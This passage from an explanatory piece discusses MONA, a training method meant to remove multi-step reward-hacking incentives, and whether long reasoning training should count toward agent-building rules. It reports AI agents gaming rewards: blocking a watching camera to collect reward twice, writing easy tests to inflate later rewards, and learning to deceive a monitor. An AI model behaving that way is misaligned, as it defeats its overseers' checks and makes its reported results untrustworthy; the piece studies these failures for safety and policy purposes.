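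- **Pushing blocks.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. When it planned far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. The fully short-sighted version didn't.

An example with invented numbers shows why MONA helps in the programming task. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both receive a reward of 0.9 for being correct, but the code that follows receives 0.5 on thorough tests and 0.95 on easy ones. Ordinary training that counts later rewards in full favours easy tests, because they lead to a total of 1.85 rather than 1.4. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the 0.9 that both kinds of test receive, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier.

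The two language-model settings have only two steps per episode. Both training methods used the same tasks and rewards, and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step. That difference was enough to produce or prevent the hacking, even in such short episodes. The model read only the original task, fixed instructions and its own earlier output. A rule that counts outside observations would therefore permit the training that taught the model to deceive the monitor, while a rule about rewards carried across turns would flag that training.

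Still, the researchers never varied length in tokens, so the experiments don't show that it is unimportant. In the grid world, hacking became more likely as the agent planned over more steps. This is evidence that how many steps the reward covers matters, but that agent wasn't a language model. The settings were also artificial. For example, the researchers told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve.

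The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a 100,000-token solution is a single step. MONA doesn't protect against cheating within a step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected test cases and prints the right outputs. They warn that very long steps are hard to evaluate and advise developers to keep steps too small for the model to do unacceptable damage in one. Length matters again here because a checker has more to read in a longer step. For mathematics without tools, the potential damage is small because the model can't affect anything outside its own text until it submits an answer. A very long program is riskier if someone later runs it without understanding it.

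MONA also only removes an incentive. A model that already has a long-range goal from another stage of training could still pursue it.

### A harmless false alarm or an early stage

The argument that long reasoning is harmless, and that flagging it is a false alarm, is strongest if the aim is to prevent dangerous goals. When a model trains on a mathematics problem, it is rewarded for one answer and cannot gain by influencing people or later events. Flagging such training because the answer took 60,000 tokens would burden useful research without addressing the incentive that worries Cohen and colleagues.

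If the aim is to keep developers from becoming able to build agents, the case for treating long reasoning training as an early stage of agent training is much stronger. A developer could train a model entirely on single responses, pass an inspection, and then turn the model into a capable software agent with a little imitation training. Goals and abilities can also come from different stages of training. A model that learns to reason well from mathematics will be better at pursuing any goal it picks up later.

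However, a rule against any training that contributes to a later agent would be very broad. In the Kimi-Dev experiment, after the model had seen 200 agent runs, training on GitHub text had prepared it for agent work about as well as the full training. The rule would have to cover that training too, and probably much of the ordinary training behind any chatbot. It is more practical to permit reasoning training and watch for the conversion into an agent, but an inspector would have to look beyond reinforcement learning, because Kimi-Dev was converted by imitating recorded runs. With 100 of these runs, it matched what the original model learned from 5,016.
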